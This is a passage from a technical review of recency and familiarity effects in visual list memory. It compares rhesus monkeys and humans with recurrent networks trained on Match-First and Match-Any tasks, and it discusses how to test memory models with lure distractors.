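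Reusing a small set of pictures can lead a subject to miss real matches as well as give false "same" responses. In a test with lists of three pictures, a rhesus monkey was right in 70% of trials when the pictures came from a set of six, 23 percentage points fewer than with a set of 211. With the smaller set, its false "same" responses rose from about 5% to 21%, and it missed 39% of the real matches. A subject that finds every picture familiar can start to require a stronger memory trace before it responds "same". It then makes fewer false alarms than it otherwise would but misses more matches.

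### How long old items keep causing errors

Yakovlev and colleagues measured how long interference lasts. Two of their monkeys had trained on Match-Any with new images in every trial, so they had never seen an image return from an earlier trial. In each test session, the researchers included four old images, one each from 1, 2, 5 and 10 trials back. The monkeys wrongly responded to 80%, 66%, 38% and 10% of these, respectively, compared with 1.5% of images they had never seen.

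These false alarms follow recency closely. Yakovlev and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to them and found that the rate fell to about a third with each minute. (The formula they print, exp(−0.18*t*) with *t* in seconds, would reach a third after only six seconds. A coefficient of 0.018 matches their data and their description.)

By contrast, the two monkeys trained with a fixed set of 16 images responded wrongly to 9% of images from the preceding trial. They responded wrongly to fewer images from earlier trials, and how much earlier made no difference. A simple recency cut-off does not explain this pattern. Images came every two seconds, so in the longest trials the monkeys had to accept the trial's first image 12 seconds after seeing it. They also had to reject images from the preceding trial that they had seen less than 12 seconds before.

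Yakovlev and colleagues propose that these monkeys had learned to reset their memory at the end of each trial and kept doing so when they switched to new images. After the switch, they made false alarms to only 7% of images from one to five trials back. The other two monkeys also quickly stopped responding to most images from earlier trials when they switched to the fixed set.

Differences between studies complicate the conclusion that monkeys memorise everything without selection. Wittig and Richmond found that the "yes" rate for pictures from a preceding list still depended on recency. Yakovlev and colleagues found that the rate dropped sharply between trials, but only in animals whose training had penalised responses to old images. The monkeys' treatment of old items therefore depended on their training, so a recency pattern in one group does not establish a limit of the species.

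These errors varied with reward as well as with the time since an image last appeared. In the monkeys trained on new images, images from rewarded trials caused false alarms in 48% of cases if the monkey had seen the image once and 53% if it had seen it twice. For images from unrewarded trials, the rates were 25% and 29%. The comparison rests on two animals, but it suggests that items last seen equally long ago can leave memory traces of different strength.

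### Which item the subject remembers best

The shape of a serial position curve also depends on the delay between the list and the test. In 1985 Wright and colleagues tested pigeons, monkeys and humans on lists of four visual items, using travel slides for the animals and kaleidoscope patterns for the humans. At the shortest delay, the later an item had appeared, the better subjects remembered it. At intermediate delays, they remembered the first and last items better than the middle ones. At the longest delay, the order had reversed, and they remembered the first item best. The curve changed in this way for all three species, fastest in pigeons and slowest in humans.

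Testing two species at the same delay doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of their serial-position curves. Even if their memories change in the same way over time, a monkey's may already favour the first item while a human's still favours the last. If the monkeys in Match-First had reached that later stage, the second picture would leave a stronger trace than the third, and they would make more false alarms to it without judging its age.

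The Match-Any results count against this explanation. In that task, Wittig and Richmond's monkeys did best with the most recent picture, so their memory was still at the early stage. The explanation could work only if the delays in Match-First were much longer or if having to remember the first picture changed how well the monkeys stored it.

With sounds, the order is reversed. As the previous section described, the monkeys in *Auditory List Memory in Rhesus Monkeys* remembered the first sounds best at short delays and the last sounds best at long ones. Interference between the sounds could explain this. For up to two seconds after a list of four sounds, the monkeys recognised the last sound much less well than a sound played alone and tested after the same delay. The three earlier sounds must have interfered with memory of the last one, and this interference faded after two seconds. At 20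 and 30 seconds, the later sounds interfered with memory of the first sound instead.

The task also affects the error pattern. Yakovlev and colleagues found no advantage for the first image. Their monkeys did worse when the repeated image was the first of the trial, unless it was repeated immediately. The researchers point out that their animals had to pay attention and make a decision at every image, whereas in the usual list experiments only one test item follows the list. So a trace model with a single rate of fading, such as the one in the previous section, is at best an approximation for one combination of items, delay and task.

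### Rule-followers can make the same errors

A sloping curve in Match-First can also come from a subject that follows the rule but sometimes fails to notice a picture. Suppose such a subject treats the first picture it notices as the sample, answers "no" if it notices none, and makes no other mistakes. If it misses the real sample but notices the second picture, it compares the test picture with the second. The following rates are calculated for this imagined subject, with the noisy trace agent from the previous section for comparison.

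| Subject in Match-First, lists of four | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 (sample) | Slope | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower who misses 20% of pictures | 3% | 16% | 80% | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| Rule-follower who misses 50% of pictures | 13% | 25% | 50% | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Noisy trace agent | 0.3% | 23% | 60% | −0.23 | 0.14 |

The very inattentive rule-follower never uses the age of an item, yet it shows both signs of recency, a negative slope and a small residual. A subject that notices every picture but confuses their order would produce a similar curve, because it would mistake the second picture for the first more often than it would mistake the third for the first.

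Comparing responses to A-X-A-A and X-X-A-A would distinguish these subjects from the trace agent, which says "yes" equally often to both. The rule-follower who misses half the pictures would say "yes" on 62.5% of A-X-A-A trials and 12.5% of X-X-A-A trials.

Without such trials, the best argument for recency in monkeys is that it explains their behavior in both of Wittig and Richmond's tasks. Missing a picture or confusing the order within a list might explain the errors in Match-First, but not why false alarms to pictures from a preceding list depend on how recently those pictures appeared.

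### Similar pictures

A subject can also say "yes" because the test picture resembles the sample, regardless of when the test picture last appeared. If similarity acts independently of position, it raises the false-alarm rates at lags 1 and 2 by about the same amount, so the slope of the line stays about the same. But similarity can interact with position, for instance if a subject's memory of the first picture blends with the second.

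Tsuda and colleagues propose checking whether false alarms depend on which picture comes first. In an X-A-X-A trial with a set of five pictures, the first picture can be any of the four other than A. If a subject relies purely on recency, each of the four should account for 25% of the false alarms. If one accounts for most of them, the subject must be confusing particular pictures or combinations. Tsuda and colleagues made this comparison in networks, but for monkeys they list it as a prediction still to be tested. The published slope averages over the identities of the pictures, so it cannot distinguish these two explanations.

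Other tasks measure similarity more directly. *Sharpened Visual Memory Representations Are Reflected in Inferotemporal Cortex* (2025) used a modified version of the mnemonic similarity task, in which some pictures resemble earlier ones without being identical. Two monkeys looked at each picture for half a second, then moved their eyes to one of two targets to report whether it was new or an exact repeat. No picture appeared more than twice in all of training and testing. A picture that is only similar to an earlier one has not appeared before, so if a monkey calls it a repeat, recency of the picture itself can't be the cause. Adding such pictures to Match-First would show how many of the monkeys' false alarms come from resemblance.

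### More than one kind of memory

Other experiments suggest that monkeys have more than the single nonselective memory that Wittig and Richmond describe. In *An assessment of cognitive control in monkeys and orangutans*, Brady reports a double dissociation between working memory and familiarity in rhesus monkeys: each can change while the other stays the same. For example, giving a monkey a second task during the delay impairs working memory but leaves familiarity intact. According to Brady, working memory contributes most when the images are well known and familiarity is unreliable.

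Match-First with five pictures meets both conditions, so monkeys should have reason to use working memory in this task. They still showed a recency pattern, which could mean that working memory was too weak to protect the first picture from the distractors. Alternatively, the monkeys may have used both kinds of memory, and the curve may reflect the mixture. Adding a second task during the delay could help decide between these explanations. If it lowered the hit rate for the first picture but left false alarms to early distractors unchanged, the hits and false alarms would have different sources.

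*Similar time course of fast familiarity and slow recollection processes* compares humans with macaques and describes a fast sense of familiarity and a slower process of recollection in both. When monkeys respond quickly, a disproportionate share of their errors are false alarms to familiar pictures, and setting a deadline increases false alarms in particular. Pushing a monkey to respond fast may therefore make it look more dependent on familiarity than it would with more time. The paper also cautions that repeating pictures within a session may involve different processes from those used for pictures seen in only one trial, especially when the same two images recur throughout.

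### Instruction and training

Monkeys and humans received equivalent lists and pictures but different preparation. As Tsuda and colleagues describe, monkeys in such experiments need months of shaping, in which the trainer rewards successive steps towards the full task, including sitting still and keeping the eyes on a point on the screen. Humans can hear the rule and complete the test within a day. A monkey has to infer from reward alone that only the first picture counts, and habits from earlier training may persist. For example, if it first learned to respond whenever a picture was repeated, it would have learned to accept the items that serve as distractors in Match-First.

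Wittig and colleagues considered language, understanding of the rules, and the capacity and selectivity of working memory as possible reasons for the difference between monkeys and humans. Tsuda and colleagues add that monkeys may be at an earlier stage of learning the same task.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that monkeys and humans hold items in mind differently. Cook, Wright and Sands (1991), in *Interstimulus interval and viewing time effects in monkey list memory*, tested two rhesus monkeys on lists of 6 and 10 items. Longer viewing of each item improved their accuracy, but longer gaps between items tended to lower it. Humans usually improve with longer gaps, which researchers take as a sign that they use the time to rehearse. A human in Match-First can silently repeat a name for the first picture while the distractors pass, but an animal that does not rehearse has to keep the picture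 in memory some other way.

Memory capacity may also affect error patterns. Elmore and Wright (2014), in *Monkey Visual Short-Term Memory Directly Compared to Humans*, trained two monkeys to detect which item in an array had changed, using the same stimuli, viewing times and delays as for humans. Despite extensive training, the monkeys were less accurate than the humans with arrays of two, four and six items. The items appeared together, so the monkeys' lower accuracy did not come from a habit of judging which item was most recent. A subject with a smaller or noisier memory would forget the first picture of a list more often and might then rely on recency even if it had understood the rule.

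Human subjects who learned Match-First from reward alone, without instructions, would make a better comparison group for the monkeys. If they also accepted early distractors at first, the difference between the species would be due more to how they learned the task than to the kind of memory they have.

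## Recurrent networks trained on the monkey tasks

A neural network with random starting weights has neither the monkeys' earlier training nor the humans' instructions, and an experimenter can pause its training at any point to test what it has learned. Tsuda and colleagues therefore used networks to study how the monkeys' error pattern might arise. They trained the networks on all eight variants of the three matching tasks, using network size as a proxy for memory capacity and the number of training trials as a proxy for understanding of the task.

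### Design

The networks were LSTMs with 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 units. Each trained for 50,000 trials, with rewards of +5 and −5 and a weight update after every third trial. This scheme did not reward recency. Tsuda and colleagues tested the networks before training and after 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 trials, using 5,000 test trials each time. They trained ten networks of each size on each variant, 560 in total.

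In most of the experiments, the network received each item as a single number, from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100, and a 0 during the blank step between trials. Items 1 and 2 were therefore more similar than items 1 and 5 before any learning. The network also received its own previous response and the reward for it, so the outcome of one trial strongly affected its activity in the next.

Larger networks learned faster. Networks of every size mastered Same-Different with two items, but only some mastered Match-First with five, and none came near a perfect score on Match-Any with five. Match-Any was the hardest task for the networks, as it was for monkeys and humans.

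With five items and lists of four, only 5⁴ = 625 lists are possible, so on average a network received each list about 80 times during training and could have memorised the answers.

### From random to selective answers

Tsuda and colleagues looked most closely at 25-unit networks trained on Match-First with five items and lists of four, the variant in which the errors of monkeys and humans differed most clearly.

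An untrained network might answer "yes" on every trial, which gives a slope and a residual of zero. One example network was right in 51% of trials before training, 83% after 20,000 trials and 97% after 50,000. At the intermediate stage, the networks had a negative slope and a small residual, like the monkeys. With more training, the slope returned to about zero and the residual grew, so the curve resembled the human one. Networks of all sizes went through this sequence in this variant. Tsuda and colleagues suggest, based on this sequence, that monkeys may be at an earlier stage of learning than humans.

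The residual adds little information beyond accuracy. The two had a correlation above 0.9 in every variant except Match-Any with 100 items, which the networks had trouble learning. Much of this correlation follows from how the two measures are calculated. If half the trials are matches, the hit rate is *h*, and the false-alarm rate is *f* regardless of where the test item last appeared, then accuracy is (*h* + 1 − *f*)/2 and the residual is *h* − *f*, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The evidence for a recency-like phase therefore comes mainly from the slope.

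After 50,000 trials the networks responded selectively, but they still stored the distractors. Their activity after the third item differed clearly according to which distractors had appeared. These networks kept every item in memory while producing an error pattern like that of humans, which Wittig and colleagues took as a sign of selective memory.

### Which first items lead to errors

Pure recency predicts that each of the four possible first items accounts for 25% of the false alarms to lists of the form X-1-X-1.

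Tsuda and colleagues found that the shares ranged from 0% to 89% after 20,000 training trials. When the test item was 1, lists beginning 2-1 accounted for 68% of the false alarms to X-1-X-1, and lists beginning 5-1 accounted for 0.3%. Errors became more common as the first item got numerically closer to the test item, and the same happened with X-X-A-A.

Differences this large cannot be due to chance. If a network made 20 errors of one type and the true shares were equal, each first item would account for five of them, give or take two. The averages over ten networks would be much closer to 25%.

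Tsuda and colleagues write that this result rules out a simple recency-based strategy. It does rule out the simplest one, in which an agent identifies every item correctly and then considers only how long ago it appeared.

### How the second item can distort the memory of the first

Tsuda and colleagues instead offer an explanation based on how the network's activity represents a list. The activity of 25 units at one moment is a point in 25-dimensional space. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such points vary most, and three directions captured over 87% of the variation.

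After the last item of a list, the points from a fully trained network formed 25 separate clusters, one for each combination of first and last item. The match clusters formed a band with the non-match clusters around it. In a network trained for only 20,000 trials, the clusters overlapped, so the network could mistake a non-match for a match. A network that represents "equals" could produce the 25 separate clusters, but so could one that has learned 25 answers, so the clusters don't show which kind of network this is.

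Overlap explains why errors occur but not why they resemble those of a recency heuristic. To explain the resemblance, Tsuda and colleagues examined activity after the third item, just before the test item. They sorted the points into five groups by the first item, found the centre of each group and fitted a line through the five centres. They call the line's direction the first sorting direction. They then found the second and third sorting directions in the same way, using lists that began with item 1.

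The angle between the first two sorting directions averaged 38.5° after 20,000 trials and 61.5° after 50,000 (*p* = 0.001 across the ten networks). So at the earlier stage, the first and second items shifted the activity in similar directions, and the network could partly confuse their effects.

A small calculation shows how this can imitate recency. In the extreme case, the angle is zero and both items shift the activity along the same line. Let the position on that line be the first item plus 0.2 times the second. Lists that begin with item 1 then lie between 1.2 and 2.0. A list that begins 2-1 lies close to them, at 2.2, so a test item of 1 is likely to produce a false "yes". Lists of the form 2-X-1-1, where X is 2, 3, 4 or 5, lie farther away, between 2.4 and 3.0, and should cause fewer errors. The network would therefore make more mistakes when the 1 appeared in second place than in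 third, even though it does not use the age of the 1.

The effect disappears for items in the middle of the range. If the test item is 3, a list that begins 2-3 is at 2.6. Lists of the form 2-X-3 are at 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 or 3.0, which also average 2.6, so on average a 3 in second place brings the list no closer to lists that begin with 3 than a 3 in third place does. For test items 2 and 4, the second item moves lists on one side closer and lists on the other side farther away, and the two effects roughly cancel.

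Tsuda and colleagues therefore predicted that only the two end items would show the recency-like slope, whereas an agent that judges items by their age should show it for every item. When they calculated the slope separately for each test item, it was clearly negative for item 1 (*p* = 0.002) and item 5 (*p* = 0.005), but not for items 2, 3 and 4 (*p* between 0.28 and 0.79). This is their best evidence against recency. However, with only ten networks, the tests could have missed a weak slope for the middle items, and directly comparing the end and middle slopes would be more convincing than five separate tests.

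On this reading, the network at 20,000 trials already compares the test item with the first item, but it makes mistakes because the second item has distorted its memory of the first. More training reduces these mistakes by separating the two items' effects.

Some details fit less well. In an example network, the angle between the first two directions was 61° after 20,000 trials, about the average that the ten networks reached only after 50,000. The size of the angle therefore does not determine which phase a network is in. The angle between the second and third directions fell from 76° to 62° with training, moving further from 90°.

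The third item also seems to matter. In the same network, its sorting direction was at 130° to the first item's after 20,000 trials. An angle above 90° means that a 1 in third place shifts the activity away from that for lists beginning with 1, which would make false alarms to X-X-1-1 even rarer. The same item had opposite effects depending on whether it appeared two steps or one step before the test, which a supporter of the recency account could call a crude code for age. Tsuda and colleagues tested the change across networks only for the first two directions, so it is unclear how general the third item's effect is.

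The angle and the errors both change during training, so their correlation does not establish that one causes the other. A more direct test would be to shift a network's activity along the second sorting direction just before the test item and check whether false alarms change as predicted.

### Items with no built-in order

The experimenters chose the order from 1 to 5, since pictures have no such numbers. Tsuda and colleagues therefore trained new networks on items that all differed equally from one another. Each item was a list of five digits with a single 1, so item 1 was 1-0-0-0-0 and item 2 was 0-1-0-0-0. The negative slope appeared again after 20,000 trials but was gone after 50,000.

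This time, each first item accounted for about 25% of the false alarms when averaged over ten networks, as the recency account predicts. But the errors of individual networks were very uneven. One tended to mistake lists that began with 4 for lists that began with 1, while another made this mistake with lists that began with 2.

The average looked even because each network had its own pattern. If four networks each made all their errors after a different first item, the average share would be 25% for each item, although no single network's errors were even. The earlier networks' patterns showed up in the average because the numbers gave all of those networks the same order.

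Averaging over items can also mislead. In the networks that received numbers, the overall slope suggested a general preference for older items, but the slope came from items 1 and 5. To identify a strategy, an experimenter should therefore break the errors down by network and by item before averaging.

To explain the individual patterns, Tsuda and colleagues measured the distances between clusters of activity for lists with different first items. All ten networks made more false alarms when the clusters for two first items were closer together. The correlation between distance and error rate averaged −0.68 and ranged from −0.54 to −0.80. A correlation of −0.68 accounts for a little under half the variation in error rates.

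Five clusters have only ten distances between them, but the reported *p*-values fit calculations with 20 data points. The calculations seem to include each distance twice, once for each order of the two items, which would make the result for a single network look more certain than it is. The overall finding does not depend on this, because ten correlations would all be negative by chance only about one time in a thousand.

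These distances explain which first items a network confuses, but not why an A in second place causes more false alarms than an A in third place. The earlier explanation relied on items at the two ends of a line. Without a built-in order there need not be any ends, and in one of the example networks the clusters formed a circle, so the recency-like slope in these networks still lacks a full explanation. The second item may shift the activity towards lists that begin with that item, whichever item it is. If so, the slope should be negative for all five test items, which a breakdown by item could check.

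Networks can also differ in how they hold an item in memory. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes over 35,000 recurrent networks trained to tell cues apart after a delay. Depending on the task and training settings, networks could develop regions where activity changes very slowly or cycles that activity repeats. Averaging over networks of both kinds would not give an accurate description of either mechanism.

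### Phases that sparse testing misses

At first, the recency-like phase did not appear in every variant. It was less visible with 100 items, and in some variants only the smaller networks seemed to go through it. Tsuda and colleagues consider that some networks may learn differently, but they also found two faults in their testing that could hide the phase.

The first was too few test trials. With a large set of items, a distractor seldom returns as the test item. Suppose half of 5,000 test trials are non-matches and the distractors come at random from the whole set:

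| Items in the set | Test trials | Trials of the form X-A-X-A | Standard error of the slope, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 400 | 3 percentage points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 25 | 11 percentage points |
| 100 | 100,000 | 495 | 3 percentage points |

The last column assumes a false-alarm rate of about 20% at both distractor positions. With 100 items and 5,000 trials, a single network's slope would have to be very steep to be distinguishable from noise. When Tsuda and colleagues tested the same network with 30,000 and then 100,000 trials, they found a recency-like pattern that was not apparent in the first 5,000.

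The other fault was too much training between tests. Some networks moved from random to selective answers so quickly that the recency-like phase began and ended between two tests. In one case, tests after 0, 11,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000 trials showed no such phase. The researchers saw it only after they added tests, including some every 2,000 trials between 5,000 and 15,000.

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) report in *Ghost mechanism* that sudden improvement of this kind is common in recurrent networks. They study networks that must hold back a response for a set time, and they reduce the problem to one adjustable number, *r*. The delay is the time activity takes to pass through a bottleneck, about π/(2√*r*), so training must reduce *r* to a quarter to double it. When *r* is already small, a slight change in it alters the delay greatly, so performance can stay flat for a long time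 and then change abruptly. The model describes activity in continuous time and cannot predict when a particular LSTM will improve, but it gives a reason to test more often than every 10,000 trials.

Testing more often raises the risk of a false positive, because each extra test is another chance to find a negative slope by accident. With 11 independent tests and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 43%. Tsuda and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying the direction of the slope in advance. Retesting the newly found phase in freshly trained networks would reduce it further. Adding test trials at a single stage of training does not raise the risk in the same way, since it makes the estimate more precise whatever the result.

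### Paying networks for recency

Tsuda and colleagues also encouraged recency on purpose. They changed the reward for two wrong answers in Match-First and left the rest as they were:

| Trial | Correct answer | "Yes", original reward | "Yes", recency reward | "No", both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-X-X-A | yes | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| X-A-X-A | no | −5 | +3 | +5 |
| X-X-A-A | no | −5 | +1 | +5 |
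| X-X-X-A | no | −5 | −5 | +5 |

As expected, the negative slope became larger and appeared earlier. The networks also learned the correct rule faster, reaching 72.4% accuracy after 12,000 trials, while networks with the original rewards reached 77.6% after 20,000. Tsuda and colleagues suggest that recency may act as a "catalytic strategy", a suboptimal solution that helps the learner reach the best one. They compare it to the shaping of laboratory monkeys.

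The new rewards may also have helped by giving the network more information about position per trial. The original scheme penalized a "yes" to any non-match by the same amount. In the new scheme, the reward for "yes" depended on where the test item had appeared before, and the network was trained to predict that reward. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by swapping the amounts, giving +1 for X-A-X-A and +3 for X-X-A-A. If networks still learned faster, the extra information would be the more likely cause.

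Discouraging recency has helped in a different task. In free recall, a subject studies a list and then reports the items in any order. *A neural network model of free recall learns multiple memory strategies* reports that the best networks encoded each item's position in the list, and that networks learned to do this more often when they could not rely on recency. Free recall requires a network to retrieve many items, while Match-First requires one comparison, so the findings do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the effect of rewarding recency depends on the task.

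In the Match-First experiment, networks with the recency reward made errors unevenly across first items, with shares ranging from 0% to 76%. The pattern was in the same direction as before. Tsuda and colleagues had expected the errors to be evenly spread.

This result weakens the evenness test but does not prove that it fails. If the networks used recency, their uneven errors show that the test can miss it. But they may not have used it, because following the rule still earned the most points under the new scheme. The correct "no" to X-A-X-A earned 5 points, and the wrong "yes" earned 3. The change reduced the points lost through a false alarm from 10 to 2 for X-A-X-A and to 4 for X-X-A-A. Tsuda and colleagues also had no network that they knew was using recency, so they could not check their test on one.

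### Can recency produce uneven errors?

An agent that relies on recency can still confuse similar items. It must find its memory of the test item before it can judge how old that memory is, and it may pick the wrong one.

People's recognition errors depend on both time and similarity. In *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on about 9.4 million responses from people who reported whether each image in a long series had appeared before. In the model, each image is a point in a space where similar images lie close together, the memory of an image drifts randomly over time, and a person answers "seen" if the nearest memory is close enough to the current image. Both people and the model made more false alarms on new images that resembled earlier ones. In one dataset, the false-alarm rate rose by 6 to 8 percentage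 points for each 0.1 increase in similarity. A version of the model in which memories faded without drifting predicted the responses less well.

The same idea applies to Match-First. Suppose an agent stores each item as a number. At every step, each stored number stays the same with probability 1/2, or moves up or down by one with probability 1/4 each. When the test item arrives, the agent finds the closest stored number, choosing the more recent one in a tie, and answers "yes" only if that number was stored three steps earlier. This agent answers from age alone and has no separate record of the first item. The following false-alarm rates and shares can be calculated exactly for a test item of 1.

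| First item | X-1-X-1, rate | Share of errors | X-X-1-1, rate | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5% | 64% | 10.8% | 68% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 29% | 4.3% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 6.8% | | 4.0% | |

The errors are highly uneven. The shares for first items 2 and 5 in X-1-X-1 are 64% and 0.5%, close to the 68% and 0.3% that Tsuda and colleagues observed, although the step sizes here were chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The agent also has a negative slope, because its memory of a 1 drifts further in two steps than in one, so it is more likely to overlook the 1. Uneven errors therefore rule out only a recency agent that never confuses its items.

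The same calculation supports Tsuda and colleagues on another point. The agent's slope is −0.03 for test items 1 and 5, and about −0.04 for items 2, 3 and 4, so it should look at least as recency-like for the middle items as for the end items. The real networks, however, showed a clear slope only for the end items. The slopes for individual test items are therefore stronger evidence against recency in these networks than the uneven errors are. Other mixtures of recency and similarity might predict different slopes for the middle items, and the result covers only networks that received their items as numbers.

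The argument is less conclusive for the items with no built-in order, because the correlation of −0.68 is compatible with both accounts. The network must learn its own similarities between these items, and a recency agent that did so would also make errors that follow the distances between clusters.

Properly checking the evenness test requires an agent whose strategy is known. An experimenter could train networks on a task in which the lag determines the correct answer (for example, "yes" is correct whenever the test item last appeared two or three steps back), then count their errors by first item. Neither such a check nor a replication of the original count seems to have appeared since 2023. Shetty and Kreiman also study a network that must ignore returning distractors, but they do not cite the earlier experiment.

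A hand-built network offers another check because its designer can directly control how similar the items are. In the network of Amit and colleagues, which responds only to familiarity, two images share on average about two of their 100 neurons. If the test image instead shared 30 neurons with the sample, and 90% of the sample's group was active, 27 of the test image's neurons would already be on. The test image would then switch on only about 33 more, below the threshold of 36, and the network would wrongly answer "yes". With 10 shared neurons, the test image would switch on about 41, and the network would correctly reject it. The network's false alarms would therefore depend heavily on which image came first.

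## Testing networks with distractors they have just seen

Many matching experiments use a new item on the trials that require "no", so an agent can answer correctly from familiarity alone. Suppose half of all trials are matches, and an agent answers "yes" to every item it has seen in the current trial. If every nonmatching test item is new, the agent scores 100%. If half of the nonmatching test items are distractors from the same trial, it scores 75%, and if all of them are, it scores 50%.

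When a distractor is a lure, an item the network has just seen, the rule and the crude recency heuristic give opposite answers. Researchers have to report the false-alarm rate for lures separately, because an average over all non-matches can hide a high rate on lures. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), for example, 15 language models performing the 2-back task answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures but 4% of other non-matches.

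Amit and colleagues trace the use of lures in matching tasks to Miller and Desimone, who gave monkeys lists such as A-B-B-A and required them to ignore the repeated B. They add that experiments with the standard matching task have not usually measured false alarms to distractors. Most tests of memory in neural networks don't measure them either.

### Networks that detect familiarity

For over twenty years, researchers have built networks for familiarity detection, many of which store an item by changing their connections. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active, while an anti-Hebbian rule weakens it. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) credits Bogacz and Brown with an early anti-Hebbian network for recognition, which has an advantage when items resemble one another because it tends to suppress their common features.

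Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott (2022), in *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, let training choose the rule. Their network, HebbFF, has no recurrent connections and stores items only in a matrix *A* of changeable connections:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = λ*A*ₜ + η*h*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ

Here *x* is the current item, *h* is the activity of the network's hidden neurons, and η sets the size and direction of the change. After *k* more items, an item's contribution to *A* has shrunk to λ^*k* of its original size, so HebbFF is a trained version of the fading trace described earlier. Training usually made η negative, especially when repetitions were far apart. A repeated item then produces a weaker response and hardly changes the connections, which protects the memories already stored.

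Tyulmankov and colleagues also trained an LSTM on their task, in which each item was either new or a copy of the item *R* steps earlier. Every copy required "yes", so the network never had to reject an item it had seen. When trained with *R* = 3, the LSTM detected repetitions at that interval but failed at all others. When trained with both 3 and 6, it could also handle the intervals in between but did poorly outside that range. HebbFF, trained at a single interval, also worked at shorter and slightly longer ones. The researchers attribute the LSTM's failures to the way its memory of an item can change form from step to step, since training only ensures that the network can read that memory at the intervals where repetitions occurred in training. The LSTM trained with *R* = 3 thus behaved more like a three-back responder than a familiarity detector, although the task only required it to report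 whether an item had appeared before.

Later familiarity tests also lacked lures. *Continual familiarity decoding from recurrent connections in spiking networks* adapted the same task, with each item equally likely to be new or a repeat. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, the networks had to distinguish a familiar stimulus from a new one.

Broader collections of memory tasks can have the same weakness. In *Decoding the Enigma*, Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) trained recurrent networks and Transformers on ten working-memory tasks totaling one million trials. In their serial recognition task, a network sees a list of patterns. Then, for each position in the list, it chooses between the correct pattern and a wrong one. The wrong pattern never comes from the list, so a network that always picks the more familiar pattern is right every time, even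 if it has forgotten the order.

### Five tasks and two kinds of memory

Shetty and Kreiman included lures in two of their network's five image-memory tasks:

| Task | What the network must report | Is familiarity enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample matching | Whether the test image matches the sample, after a blank delay | Yes |
| Matching through distraction | The same, with other images during the delay | Only if wrong test images are new |
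| Matching while categorising | The same, and the category of each distractor | Only if wrong test images are new |
| Final repetition report | At the end of a sequence, whether any image repeated | Yes |
| Online repetition detection | After each image, whether it has appeared before in the trial | Yes |

Matching through distraction is Match-First with a blank interval between images, and online repetition detection is Match-Any with a question after every image. Two different chairs do not count as a match in any of the tasks.

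Each image first passes through DINOv2, an image-recognition network that other researchers had trained. Shetty and Kreiman kept its weights fixed while the memory network learned. DINOv2 converts each image into 384 numbers, which a trained layer reduces to 64.

The network then stores information in two ways. One is an activity state, a list of 64 numbers that changes with each image. The other is a 64-by-64 matrix that associates "keys", which the network uses for lookup, with "values", which represent image content. Earlier work had raised the question of which kind of storage matters. In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019) used trained networks to investigate whether temporary changes in connections can hold a memory without persistent activity. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term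 synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) found that recurrent networks could retain an object despite distractors, with or without such changes.

When an image appears, the network looks up its key *k* in the association matrix *F* and retrieves the value *Fk*. It then changes *F* so that the same key will retrieve something closer to the image's own value *v*. The standard form of this update is

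*F*ₙₑᵥ = *F* + β(*v* − *Fk*)*k*ᵀ

where β is the size of the step. If *k* has length 1, the retrieved value moves the fraction β of the way towards *v*. The network answers before it makes this change, so the current image cannot match itself.

The network can decide whether an image is a repeat using the cosine similarity between the retrieved value and *v*, which depends on their directions but not their strengths. Both kinds of memory decay during a blank delay, but uniform decay of *F* does not change the direction of *Fk*. This may help explain why accuracy in sample matching did not fall with delay (92.5% without one and 94.2% after 256 time units), whereas animals usually forget. The network also receives the strength of its memories as an input, so it could still use a fading trace.

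The network receives explicit cues about the task, the time, the number of images so far and the role of each image, including which one is the sample. Half of the training objective covered the five tasks, and the rest covered related exercises, such as recognising whether an image had appeared in a particular role. Shetty and Kreiman trained three models on labelled examples, starting each from different random weights, and tested them all on twelve groups of 64 photographs not used in training.

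### A lure of constant age

For the tests with distractors, Shetty and Kreiman divided the interval between sample and test image into 16 slots of four time units. Each slot was either entirely blank or ended with a distractor. The eighth slot had a distractor in every condition, and this distractor served as the lure. The network always answered 65 time units after the sample and 33 after the lure, however many other distractors there were.

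When the wrong test images were new, balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections) was above 97% in matching through distraction and above 95% in matching while categorising. The results for lures were very different:

| Distractors | Lag of the lure | Lag of the sample | "Yes" to the lure, distraction only | "Yes" to the lure, while categorising | "Yes" to the sample, both tasks |
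|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 15.3% | 100% |
| 16 | 9 | 17 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 100% |

With one distractor in the distraction-only task, the models accepted both the sample and the lure every time, so their balanced accuracy on sample and lure trials was 50%, which is chance level. The percentages are consistent with 72 lure trials per condition (12 groups × 2 versions of each sequence × 3 models), so 8.3% corresponds to six errors and 15.3% to eleven.

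The models had trained with 0, 1, 2 and 4 distractors. Sixteen distractors were far outside this range, but the condition in which the models accepted every lure was within it, so an unfamiliar number of distractors cannot explain that failure.

A trace that fades only with time cannot explain the change from 100% to 8.3%. The lure and the sample each had the same age in both conditions, so an agent that judged only elapsed time would have accepted the lure equally often in both.

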